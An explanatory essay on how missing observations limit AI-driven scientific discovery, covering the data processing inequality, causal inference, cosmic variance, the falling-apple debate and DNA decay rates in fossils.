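# Data scarcity as a limit on AI-driven discovery

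## Data, computation and three ways data can be missing

Data scarcity limits AI-driven discovery because some knowledge depends on observations nobody has. Reasoning can connect existing observations, expose errors in them and draw out overlooked consequences, but it cannot supply a measurement that nobody took. Artificial intelligence reduces the time and money that reasoning takes, so as AI systems improve, the pace of discovery in many sciences depends more on which observations exist and how quickly people can make new ones.

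Some missing data can never be recovered. Nobody measured the temperature of a particular village pond on a particular morning in 1650, and probably nothing survives from which anyone could work it out to the nearest degree. Other missing data can be collected with enough effort. For example, a chemist who wants the melting point of a new compound can make some and heat it. The distinction matters because a faster or smarter AI system changes the prospects of filling each kind of gap differently.

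### Measurement, simulation, trace and prior

A measurement is a record produced by physical interaction with the thing under study, so a difference in that thing could have changed the record. When a parent puts a thermometer in a child's ear, for example, radiation from the child's body acts on the sensor, and a healthier child would have produced a lower number. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of measurement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, though most contemporary authors agree that it involves interaction with a concrete system. Measurement can also include calculation. An ear thermometer, for instance, uses a formula to convert infrared radiation into degrees. JCGM's *2.1 measurement*, the entry in the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines measurement in terms of "experimentally obtaining"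 a value, and a note extends that phrase to models and to calculations from theory.

A simulation calculates what would happen if a given model and given starting values were correct. A mortgage calculator, for example, starts from a loan, an interest rate and a monthly payment, and applies the same rule month after month to find the balance after ten years. If the borrower loses a job in year three and stops paying, the calculator's figure will no longer match the bank's ledger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) more technically defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. People can easily mistake simulated output for measured data, since scientists often display it the way an instrument would display measurements. The encyclopedia gives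 the example of ocean currents, where this kind of display creates "the appearance that the simulation is measuring a system".

A trace is a present-day physical remnant of a past event, such as a muddy paw print on the kitchen floor. Sciences that study the past depend on traces. Gohau (2012), in *Des sciences palétiologiques (Whewell) aux archives de la nature*, argues that geologists need them much as historians need archives, because history always involves some contingency and so nobody can deduce the Earth's past from its present state alone. Traces also change after the event. Malaterre (2024), in *Overdetermination, underdetermination, and epistemic granularity in the historical sciences*, distinguishes processes that create, preserve, modify and destroy the information in them. The dog creates the paw print, drying preserves it, a passing shoe smears it, and a mop destroys it.

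Suppose a shoe has smeared a paw print on the floor, leaving only a smudge. The homeowner still concludes that the dog came in, because no other animal lives there. This background belief is a prior, which is what a reasoner considers likely before seeing the data in question, usually from experience with other data. The homeowner combines the prior with the smudge to make a reconstruction, an estimate of something nobody observed. The estimate is probably right, but if a fox got in that night, the homeowner will blame the dog with the same confidence, and the smudge may contain nothing that could correct the mistake. An AI system that fills in a damaged record is in the same position, with far more priors.

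### Destroyed, never recorded, not yet measured

Sometimes data is missing because someone destroyed the record. In NASA's *The Apollo 11 Telemetry Data Recordings*, a search team concluded that staff had most likely erased and reused the tapes that held the best-quality recordings of the first moonwalk.

A missed observation is an event that someone could have recorded when it happened but did not. The same search produced an example. The cards that tracked withdrawals of tape from a federal records centre often had "NASA Goddard", the name of an entire space flight centre, where a person's name should have been. Writing down the person's name would have taken a few seconds, but interviews with retired staff decades later did not establish who took the boxes.

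Unmeasured data do not exist yet, but the thing to be measured does, so someone could obtain them with time, money and equipment. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes this problem for antibodies, the immune proteins that attach to specific targets. Large databases list many antibody sequences without recording what each one binds to or how tightly. A laboratory can find out by making the antibody and exposing it to a target.

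More money and time can reliably supply only the unmeasured kind of missing data. Whether destroyed records and missed observations can be replaced depends on what they were about. A laboratory that loses its notes on the boiling point of a liquid can boil the liquid again in an afternoon. A single event, such as one eruption or one conversation, cannot be repeated, so its data can be recovered only if other traces survive. Where no sufficient trace survives and nobody can repeat the measurement, the data are irrecoverable. A bigger budget can then pay only for a more thorough search for traces or a better analysis of the ones at hand.

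Unmeasured data can also become irrecoverable. A drilling team could measure the chemistry of an undrilled glacier next summer, but that information may be lost once the ice has melted, so some measurements have a deadline.

One common kind of gap fits none of these descriptions neatly. Ding separates gaps that exist because nobody has done the experiment from gaps that arise afterward, when researchers leave failed trials, side observations and unexplained results out of their papers. Those results still exist in a notebook or on a drive, but a scientist elsewhere who needs them may not know that. Researchers can fill this second kind of gap by disclosing the results, which costs little compared with a new experiment. If the laboratory throws the notebook away first, the results belong in the category of destroyed data.

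### Fields that fit inside a computer and fields that do not

These distinctions matter more than they did a few years ago because AI has moved so quickly in fields that need no measurements. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Software could get through that much in a day, which no human could do. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof about a day after its release,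 after running it through several independent checking programs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time.

The Riemann hypothesis was one case among many. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that people had solved hundreds of long-standing open problems with AI since September.

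This speed is possible because the same computer can propose an answer and check it. Whether the Riemann hypothesis holds depends on definitions and axioms that fit in a computer's memory, so checking an argument about it requires no observations of the physical world. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes pure mathematics, formal methods and parts of theoretical computer science as fields where the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive checks can all run as computation, so the result of one attempt feeds straight into the next.

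Much of software and algorithm design works the same way. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic evaluator scores each version. DeBardeleben recounts that it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. DeBardeleben also looks at a public table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of two limits (how many links a node may have, and how many steps may separate any two nodes). The table's log shows 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, spread over 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben cautions that older records are incomplete and that the log cannot prove AI caused the burst. Still, the task seems especially well suited to AI, because it requires no physical experiments and anyone can verify a new entry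 by counting links and steps.

To design a protein that sticks to a particular target in the body, a computer can propose thousands of candidates and score each one with a structure predictor, a program that estimates how a protein folds. This resembles the mathematical loop, but a proof that passes Lean's checks is correct, while a protein's score is only a prediction that still needs to be tested in an experiment. Ding cites the developers of BindCraft, a protein design method, who found a substantial proportion of false positives when they screened candidates with the predictor AlphaFold3. These designs looked good on the computer but failed in the laboratory.

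The same division of labour appears in Google's Co-Scientist, which generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses by having AI agents debate them. According to DeBardeleben, human experts decided which proposals received laboratory time, and researchers tested those at the bench. Computation could generate the hypotheses, but testing them required cells, reagents and time. Experiments also have to wait for instrument time and specimen preparation, and sometimes for a safety review.

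DeBardeleben considers the objection that more capable AI should also make the empirical part of science more efficient, since choosing experiments and interpreting results are forms of reasoning. DeBardeleben accepts much of this but argues that a limit remains where a task depends on something inference cannot provide: "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." This seems clearly right. An AI system may guess what the measurement would have shown, and the guess may be excellent where its priors are good. But the guess comes from other data, and if this case differs from the others in a way those data do not reflect, computation alone will not reveal the difference. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, gives an exact version of this limit. Simulation is limited too, since its models, its parameters and the tests that show where to trust it all depend on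 measurements of the world. DeBardeleben also forecasts what will become scarce in science once reasoning is abundant, but the point about measurements does not depend on that forecast.

The limit from missing data also differs from a more familiar doubt about AI's skill. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof does not transfer well outside abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. Better models could remove that doubt, but missing data would limit even a perfect reasoner, for example when evidence was destroyed before anyone recorded it.

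Whether a problem requires new data depends more on the question than on the academic field. A biologist comparing genomes that others have sequenced can do all the work on a computer, as long as those genomes contain the answer. A software engineer who wants to know whether elderly users will understand a new menu has to test it with some of them. AI can enormously speed up much of the work in empirical fields without any new observations. But unlike pure mathematics, these fields also contain questions on which further thought eventually stops helping until someone makes new observations.

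### Two shortages that go by the same name

In discussions of AI, "running out of data" usually means running out of text to train language models on. Developers use enormous quantities of it, and people have written only so much. A shortage of training text is a problem for the companies that build models, because it may slow the models' improvement or make it more expensive. It is different from a shortage of observations, which is a problem for any person or machine trying to learn about the world.

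Another internet's worth of text might well improve language models, but it would not increase the number of antibodies with a measured binding strength. Different data shortages also need different remedies. In mathematics, a developer can have a model write solutions to new problems, keep those that pass an automatic check, and train on them. This method fails for antibody binding, because only binding experiments can reliably show whether a model's answer is correct.

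The shortages of text and of observations overlap in the scientific literature, which is text that reports observations. A model trained on more papers learns about more measurements, but only those that somebody made and chose to write up. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 270 training datasets, lists the scarcity of experimental data as a separate limitation from the field's over-reliance on text. From here on, "missing data" means missing observations of the world, regardless of how much text is available.

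## Why processing data cannot add information about the world

Suppose the secretary of a village cricket club in the 1890s kept a notebook of which side won the coin toss before each match, often filling it in from memory, and got one entry in ten wrong. If no other record survives, an AI system can name the right side only nine times in ten, however long it studies the notebook, because the wrong entries look just like the right ones. This limit follows from a theorem in information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned about one thing from another.

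### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning one quantity tells you about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For two quantities X and Y,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X is x and Y is y, p(x) and p(y) are the separate probabilities of those values, and the sum runs over every pair of values. If the notebook had nothing to do with the tosses, p(x,y) would equal p(x) times p(y), every logarithm would be zero, and so would the mutual information. A perfect notebook would provide one bit per toss, but the secretary's provides about 0.53 bits because its 10% error rate leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each toss.

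Now suppose that X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, and that X affects Z in no other way. The data processing inequality is then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In the example, X is the toss, Y is the notebook entry and Z is the conclusion someone draws from the notebook. An AI system performs the step from Y to Z. Its conclusions can carry at most 0.53 bits about each toss, and conclusions from a careless analysis will carry less.

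The proof counts the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways. The first is I(X;Y) plus whatever Z adds once Y is known, which is zero because Z came from Y alone. The second is I(X;Z) plus whatever Y adds once Z is known, which cannot be negative. The two totals are equal, so I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;Y). The argument holds however Z is produced from Y, so it applies to both pencil arithmetic and a superintelligence. It also holds when the processing involves chance, so an AI system gains no information about the tosses by generating a thousand different readings of the notebook.

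The inequality applies to averages, so an analyst can still make a lucky guess about one match. It also holds only where the chain holds. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, point out that theorems of this kind are mathematical truths, but whether a given system meets their conditions is an empirical question. An AI system that can order a new experiment or open a second archive can get information about X from outside the chain.

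In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) compared what a program learns from its own predictions with what it learns from new data. They used 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of ones and zeros. The program started with the first eight digits of a string and could add one digit per round to its evidence for up to 14 rounds. When the new digits came from the rule it currently ranked highest, its accuracy on the rest of the string stayed at about 54%, hardly better than chance, and it found the true rule for only one of the 48 strings. When each new digit came from a random position in the true string, accuracy rose to 99%. When the program could choose which true digit to see, it found all 48 rules, in about five rounds on average.

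In all three versions, the program's preferred rule fit all the evidence it had accepted. A system that uses its own output as evidence can therefore look consistent while learning nothing, and only a comparison with the real string reveals this.

### Computation makes explicit what the data already imply

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, seems to be a counterexample. It became superhuman at chess without seeing any human games. It started with only the rules and a training procedure, which fit in a short program, yet it ended up with megabytes of useful knowledge about openings and tactics. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical information theory appears to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which they think is clearly wrong.

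Their explanation is that the classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know the best move in every position from the rules of chess alone, so playing millions of games would add no information. Real players have limited computing power and have to work the moves out.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had already made this idea precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with a set V of prediction methods that an observer can use, and compare how well the best method in V predicts Y with and without seeing X. The improvement from seeing X is the "V-information" that X provides about Y. If V contains every conceivable method, V-information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, processing X can increase V-information, for example when a computer decrypts a message that its reader could not otherwise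 understand.

Processing a record can help a limited observer learn more from it, which appears to violate the data processing inequality. But on average, that observer can at best do as well as an ideal observer who has the original record.

The value of the extra computation varies a great deal. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the behaviour of simple automata, rows of 64 cells that switch on and off over 48 steps according to a fixed rule. The models learned one rule quickly because its patterns repeat. They made no progress on a second rule, whose output looks random to anyone without enormous computing power. On a third they kept improving as training went on, because that rule produces complicated patterns with regularities to discover. Computer-generated data of this third type may well teach models skills they can use elsewhere, which helps explain why developers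 find synthetic training data useful.

But everything in these datasets follows from a short rule and a starting row. In the same way, AlphaZero could discover strong openings by playing against itself, but not which openings were fashionable in Paris cafés in 1850. Finzi and colleagues observe that synthetic data could replace all natural data if a big enough computer could simulate the processes that produce it. However, that simulation would itself rest on measurements.

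Computation can also make patterns in measured data explicit. For instance, analysis of the cricket notebook by computer might show that the home side apparently won eleven tosses in a row. That pattern was already in the notebook, although nobody had noticed it.

### Priors bring in information from other data

An AI system can also fill a gap in one source with information from another, which can look like creating information. Suppose the local newspaper reported the tosses too, and its reporter was wrong one time in ten, independently of the secretary. An AI system that reads both sources can have about 0.74 bits of information about each toss, compared with 0.53 from the notebook alone. The inequality still holds, because the newspaper is a second record of the tosses and the limit is now the information the two records contain together.

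Priors add information from outside the dataset in a less visible way. Suppose the club's scorebook shows who batted first but not who won the toss. If records from other clubs show that captains who win the toss choose to bat 80% of the time, the side that batted first probably won it. Someone at those other clubs had to write down both the toss and the choice, so the extra information came from measurements made elsewhere. A large AI system has learned a vast number of such regularities and can apply them without anyone noticing where they came from.

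If this village's captain liked to field first, the AI system would get most of those tosses wrong, just as the homeowner with the smudged paw print would blame the dog for a fox's visit.

A strong prior can also make a damaged record look more informative than it is. Suppose water has destroyed one letter of the surname "Sm_th" in a parish register, and 99% of the people in the district whose surname fits were called Smith, the rest Smyth. Even before anyone looks at the page, only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain about that letter. An AI system that always writes "Smith" will be right 99% of the time, but it will misrecord every Smyth whose entry was damaged this way. That may not matter to a historian counting Smiths, but it makes the reconstruction useless to someone tracing the Smyth family.

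### How small random changes erase the past

In the cricket example, the damage happened once, when the secretary misremembered. Many natural records instead pass through a long series of small changes. Sober and Steel studied what happens to information in such a series, mainly in evolution.

Take a line of beetles that either have spotted wings or do not, and suppose that at each step there is a 2% chance of switching from one state to the other. Before looking, both ancestral states seem equally likely. After one step, the present state matches the ancestor's 98% of the time. Later switches sometimes undo earlier ones, so the match rate does not fall to zero. It drifts towards 50%, where the present beetle is no better than a coin toss as a guide to its ancestor. After n steps the match rate is

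(1 + 0.96ⁿ) / 2

The 0.96 is 1 minus twice the switching probability. It is the fraction of the advantage over guessing that survives each step.

If several lines descend separately from the same ancestor, a researcher can take a majority vote among them. With five lines and ten steps, each line matches the ancestor 83% of the time, and the majority is right about 96% of the time. The table shows how quickly the number of lines needed grows as the steps increase.

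| Steps | Present matches ancestor | Information per line | Separate lines needed for a vote that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.86 bits | 1 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.35 bits | 5 |
| 50 | 56.5% | 0.012 bits | about 160 |
| 100 | 50.8% | 0.0002 bits | about 9,500 |
| 200 | 50.01% | 0.00000006 bits | about 33 million |

Some information survives after 100 steps. A researcher with 9,500 separate lines could recover the ancestor's state with good confidence. With only one line, the researcher has a 50.8% chance of being right, and better reasoning cannot raise that chance.

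The example follows from a general result, the Markov chain convergence theorem. The theorem applies to a system with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and no memory beyond its present state. If the system can eventually get from any state to any other, and does not cycle through them with a fixed period, the mutual information between past and present shrinks towards zero as the time between them grows. Sober and Steel add that it shrinks exponentially fast, which is why the last column of the table grows so steeply.

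Not every process meets these conditions. Suppose the members of a population reproduce and die at random, without mutation. Eventually every member has the same version of a trait, and this never changes. If all of them now have version A, this favours the hypothesis that everyone had A long ago over the hypothesis that only 5% did by a factor of 20, even after unlimited time.

Natural selection often makes the present less informative about the past. Whales and fish both have fins, but fins are so useful in water that both groups would probably have evolved them whatever their ancestors looked like. Sober and Steel trace this idea to Darwin, who thought useless similarities were better evidence of common ancestry than useful ones. They also find an exception: when selection favours whichever version of a trait is already common, the present state is better evidence of the past than it would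 be under pure chance. How much an AI system could learn about an ancestor therefore depends on the kind of process that separates it from the present, as well as on how long that process lasted.

### When branching keeps up with the loss

Because lineages split, living species can together preserve more information about a shared ancestor than a single chain of copies can about its original. An ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendant species may be easier to reconstruct than a more recent one with two.

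For a symmetric process with two states, like the beetle example, there is an exact threshold. Let d be the average number of branches into which each line divides per step, and let λ be 1 minus twice the switching probability. Information about the ancestor survives indefinitely if

dλ² > 1

*Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) traces this bound to work by Kesten and Stigum in 1966 and notes that it is exact when there are two states. Above the bound, someone who sees all the present-day descendants can guess the ancestor's state better than chance, however long ago the ancestor lived. At or below it, that advantage shrinks to zero as the ancestor becomes more distant.

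In the beetle example λ is 0.96, so the number of lines has to grow by more than about 8.5% per step. Splitting every line in two every eight steps is just fast enough, and every nine steps is too slow. Once the information in each line is small, it is multiplied by about λ² at each step, so the number of lines has to grow by a factor of more than 1/λ² to compensate.

Staying above the threshold guarantees only that a guess beats chance, perhaps only slightly. Descendants also share parts of their history. If a line lost its spots before splitting into fifty species, all fifty may lack spots because of that one event, so they are not necessarily fifty independent pieces of evidence. Sober and Steel report that, for a trait with two possible states, lines that separate right at the ancestor are more informative than the same number of lines that branch later.

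*Reconstruction of symmetric Potts Models* (2008) proves that the threshold is no longer exact with five or more states, because some information can survive below it. Fossils give more direct evidence of ancient organisms than living descendants do, but fossils and the DNA inside them also degrade.

### Limits set by the number of observations

Some datasets are perfectly preserved and still too small. A pollster who wants to know what share of voters support a proposal, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, needs about

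1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 9,604

responses from randomly chosen voters. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that covers 95% of cases. The two 0.5s stand for an evenly divided electorate, which is the hardest case. If only about 10% of voters support the proposal, roughly 3,500 responses are enough. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

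Suppose a pollster with 500 responses has a language model write 10,000 more in the same style. The margin of error calculated from the enlarged sample would be much smaller, even though no one else was polled. The new responses contain only what the 500 voters said and what the model had already learned about voters in general. That general knowledge may help, but if opinion has shifted since the model was trained, it will bias the estimate toward the older opinion.

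Cosmologists who study the cosmic microwave background cannot enlarge their sample the way pollsters can by telephoning more people. This faint radiation reaches Earth from every direction and varies slightly across the sky, and cosmologists use it to test theories of the early universe. They sort the variations by angular size and label each size with a number l. Low values of l are broad patterns that stretch across much of the sky, and high values are fine detail.

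A theory predicts how strong the variations at each l should be on average, over all the skies that the same physics could have produced. There is only one sky to look at, and it supplies just 2l + 1 independent values for each l. Even a perfect instrument therefore leaves a fractional uncertainty of

√(2 / (2l + 1))

in the strength at that l. This is cosmic variance. It comes to about 63% at l = 2, 10% at l = 100 and 3% at l = 1,000. For fine detail it hardly matters. For the broadest patterns it means that if the measured strength differs from the prediction by half, cosmologists cannot tell whether the theory is wrong or the sky is just slightly unusual. A cleverer analysis can avoid adding further error, but it cannot provide a second sky.

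### Observations that cannot settle what an intervention would do

A dataset can also be enormous and accurate but the wrong kind for the question. Suppose a health service has perfect records on millions of people, half of whom take a vitamin. Of those who take it, 80% are in good health, compared with 40% of those who do not. We could not tell from these records alone whether giving the vitamin to everyone would help.

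Two different worlds would produce exactly these records. In the first, taking the vitamin raises a person's chance of good health from 40% to 80%. In the second, the vitamin does nothing, but exercise has that same effect, and the half of the population that exercises is also the half that takes the vitamin. If the health service gave everyone the vitamin, the share of people in good health would rise from 60% to 80% in the first world and stay at 60% in the second.

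The records are identical in both worlds, so they contain no information about which one is real. Collecting more records of the same kind or analyzing them further would not help.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a general theory around this gap. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe it as a ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers which things tend to occur together, such as taking vitamins and being healthy. Doing covers what would happen if someone changed something. Imagining covers what would have happened to a particular person if things had gone differently. They prove that for almost every causal system, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open.

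Even a perfect experiment cannot always answer questions at the top level. Suppose the health service randomly assigned the vitamin and found that 80% of people given it were healthy, compared with 40% of those not given it. It would know that the vitamin works on average, but not how many people would be healthy with it and ill without it. That share could be anywhere from 40% to 60% of the population, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the vitamin.

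*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the ladder to ask whether AI scientists could skip experiments by mining old data such as health records. It recommends that AI systems use such data to discard weak hypotheses cheaply, but concludes that experiments remain necessary.

That seems right as a general rule, but it is slightly too strong. Observational data can answer causal questions if the researcher adds assumptions, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat such assumptions as part of what defines the field. Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer without randomly assigning people to smoke. In the vitamin case, an AI system might find a town where the only pharmacy ran out of the vitamin for a year. If the shortage had nothing to do with anyone's health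 or habits, comparing that town with its neighbours would be almost as good as an experiment. But that condition is a claim about the world that the health records alone cannot confirm.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In the 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a perfect reasoner could infer a great deal from very little data. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curving of space and time, though it might not favour the theory over others.

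In the story, Yudkowsky accepts that one bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but argues that humans have never come close to this limit. The claim is more plausible than it sounds, because thirty bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion, and three ordinary webcam frames contain about 22 million bits before compression.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023. The reply takes the claim to mean that the frames would give the superintelligence good reason to rate Newton's law of gravity highly, and general relativity fairly highly too. It argues that the number of bits is a poor guide, because what matters is whether those bits have anything to do with the question. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is a very large file that shows nothing.

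A video of a falling apple mostly shows the apple's colour and shape. Its motion suggests that things near the ground accelerate downwards at a constant rate, but many theories predict this. The camera could be inside an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything equally. To reach Newton's law of gravitation, a superintelligence would have to suppose that all masses attract each other and that a huge mass lies out of view.

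Two apples falling side by side attract each other, but too weakly for a video to show it. If anything, the video would seem to count against Newton, because the apples don't visibly approach each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and the faintest draught would hide that. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out air currents.

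Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. For an apple near the Earth's surface, relativistic effects are roughly one part in a billion. The apple falls about two centimetres over three frames, so the two theories' predictions differ by less than the width of an atom, while one pixel covers perhaps a millimetre. The classic evidence for Einstein's theory came from astronomy. Astronomers needed telescopes and long records to establish that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and they needed a solar eclipse to show that starlight bends as it passes the Sun.

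titotal also had a trick prepared. The post opens with pictures of an apple and some grass and invites readers to think about how a superintelligence might deduce relativity from them. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. If a world without those laws can produce such pictures, the pictures alone cannot establish the laws.

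Yudkowsky's defenders have some reasonable replies. The equations of general relativity are compact, and a mind used to curved geometry might find them as natural as Newton's. The frames also contain more than motion, including shadows, reflections and evidence that somebody built a camera. A universe that contains camera-builders must have fairly specific physics, and a reasoner with enough computing power could search for laws that would produce such a universe.

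These replies make it more plausible that a superintelligence would think of general relativity. It could do so with no frames at all, because mathematicians can study curved spaces without looking at anything. If Yudkowsky's claim means only that, it is probably true, but the video of the apple contributes little. A preference for simple or natural laws is a prior, and the video cannot show whether that prior suits this universe. The stronger reading of the claim, which titotal attacks, fails because three frames contain practically no information about whether Newton or Einstein was right.

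A current AI model shown the same clip could immediately name general relativity, because its training data includes the theory. Its answer would therefore draw on observations of Mercury and the eclipse, and on a century of other measurements.

### How much today's methods leave behind

These results limit how much information a dataset contains, but they don't show that existing data are close to exhausted, because today's methods may extract only a small part of that information. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) centres its account of AI-driven physics on the difference between what data contain and what an observer with limited computing power can extract from them.

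Zenil and colleagues measured such a gap with the same kind of hidden rules. This time each method saw only 16 digits of a string and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained only on those digits was right 54% of the time. Given the same digits, a program that searched through possible rules did better as the researchers let it search through longer rules, and its best version reached 75%.

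The comparison makes the search look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers drew the hidden rules from the same catalogue that the program searched, which gave it a very good prior, and because the network was tiny by current standards. Even the version of the search that was best at identifying rules found the correct one in only 37.5% of cases, because several rules often fit the 16 digits equally well. In the experiment with 14 rounds, a few well-chosen true digits had been enough to identify every rule.

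In a 2022 comment on *A Data limited future*, Hobson argued that AI was closer to the limits of its methods than to the limits of its data. He thought an ideal reasoner trained only on Wikipedia would be vastly superhuman. That is still plausible for many subjects, and later gains in sample efficiency (how well a system learns from a given amount of data) also support his view.

It is difficult to work out how much more a dataset could reveal. The limit is easy to calculate for the cricket notebook because the example came with an error rate. For a collection of genomes or a telescope archive, researchers rarely know the probabilities they would need, and Xu and colleagues note that mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate when data have many dimensions. If a new method draws a correct answer from an old archive, and its priors could not have supplied that answer, then the archive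 already contained the information. But when every method fails, researchers can't tell whether the archive lacks the answer or a better method could still find it.

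## How fossils and other natural traces lose information

For most natural records, nobody knows how much information about the past has been lost. DNA in old bone is a partial exception, because researchers have measured how fast it breaks down. But fossils also change in ways other than decay, and some of these changes leave the information intact or even add to it.

### What happens to a footprint

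The four kinds of process that Malaterre distinguishes can all act on the same fossil. When a dinosaur walked across a mudflat, each step created information about the size of its foot and the length of its stride. Sun that baked the mud and a flood that covered it with sediment could then preserve the prints, perhaps for millions of years. The weight of the rock that built up above them flattened and stretched the prints. Geologists understand this distortion well enough to work back to roughly the original shape, so the pressure modified the information without destroying it. When the rock comes back to the surface, rain and frost destroy the information by wearing the prints away.

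Some changes help geologists date material. Volcanic ash from the same layer contains a radioactive form of potassium that turns into argon at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows how long ago the ash fell.

Whether information has been modified or destroyed depends partly on what scientists know. Malaterre counts information as destroyed when nobody can make sense of what remains, so a new theory of how tissue decays can recover information that seemed lost, even though the fossil hasn't changed. But some information is lost whatever scientists know. If the mud would look the same today whichever way the dinosaur had walked, no analysis of the mud can reveal the direction, by the data processing inequality.

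### How fast DNA breaks

DNA stores genetic information in the order of four types of chemical base along a backbone. Living cells repair breaks in the backbone, but repair stops at death. Enzymes from the dead cells then cut the DNA, and microbes digest some of it. Over the following centuries, water probably does most of the damage. It detaches single bases, leaving weak points where the backbone breaks.

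In 2012 a team led by Morten Allentoft and Michael Bunce measured the speed of this decay in moa, extinct flightless birds from New Zealand. The team explained in The Conversation's *Moa bones reveal DNA half-life but Jurassic Park remains fiction* that earlier comparisons had mixed bones from different soils and climates, which hid the effect of age. The new comparison used 158 leg bones, between about 600 and 7,800 years old, from three sites within five kilometres of each other, where the ground averages about 13.1 °C. The team dated each bone and measured how much it still held of one 242-base stretch of DNA from the mitochondria, structures outside the cell nucleus that have their own DNA.

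The amount fell exponentially with age, at a rate that corresponds to about 5.5 breaks per million bonds per year. If every bond has the same yearly chance k of breaking, whatever happens to its neighbours, then the chance that a stretch of L bases is still whole after t years is

P = e^(−kLt)

where e is about 2.718. This chance falls to one half when kLt reaches 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. For the stretch that the team measured, that takes

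0.693 / (0.0000055 × 242) ≈ 521 years

So after 521 years, half of the 242-base stretches have at least one break. Scientific American's *Dinos' DNA Demise* mistakenly reported that half of all the bonds would have broken by then, as did Cossins in The Scientist. The half-life of a single bond at these sites is 0.693 / 0.0000055, or about 126,000 years, so only about 0.3% of the bonds have broken after 521 years. If half of them had, the chance of a 242-base stretch being intact would be about 1 in 10⁷², too low for the team to find any.

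Shorter stretches last longer. Researchers can usually still place a fragment of 30 bases in a genome, and the chance that one survives 10,000 years at the moa sites is

e^(−0.0000055 × 30 × 10,000) = e^(−1.65) ≈ 19%

Over a million years the exponent becomes −165, and the chance falls to about 2 in 10⁷². A trillion cells with a few billion bases each would start with only about 10²⁰ such stretches, so in practice none would be left. DNA from the cell nucleus, which holds nearly all of an animal's genes, breaks down even faster. In two moa bones the team examined more closely, it had broken down at least twice as fast as mitochondrial DNA.

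### What cold changes

DNA breaks more slowly in cold bone because molecules there less often have enough energy for the reactions that break it. Allentoft's team combined its moa result with older laboratory measurements and estimated that each 10 °C drop in temperature slows the breakage six- or sevenfold. The table applies the estimated rates to a 30-base stretch.

| Ground temperature | Half-life | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving a million years |
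|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 500 years | about 1 in 700,000 | effectively nil |
| 15 °C | 3,000 years | 10% | effectively nil |
| 13.1 °C (moa sites) | 4,200 years | 19% | effectively nil |
| 5 °C | 20,000 years | 72% | less than 1 in 100 trillion |
| −5 °C | 158,000 years | 96% | about 1% |

The laboratory measurements covered only 45 to 80 °C, so the figures for cold ground are extrapolations. Later comparisons between regions do show that DNA decays faster in warmer places, as expected. *Ancient DNA preservation in the Caribbean* (2026) estimates that DNA decays about 4 times faster in the Caribbean than in temperate North America, and about 14 times faster than in Greenland and Alaska. Even at the decay rate of the best-preserved Caribbean sample, more than 99.9% of fragments would be too short to use after about 5,300 years.

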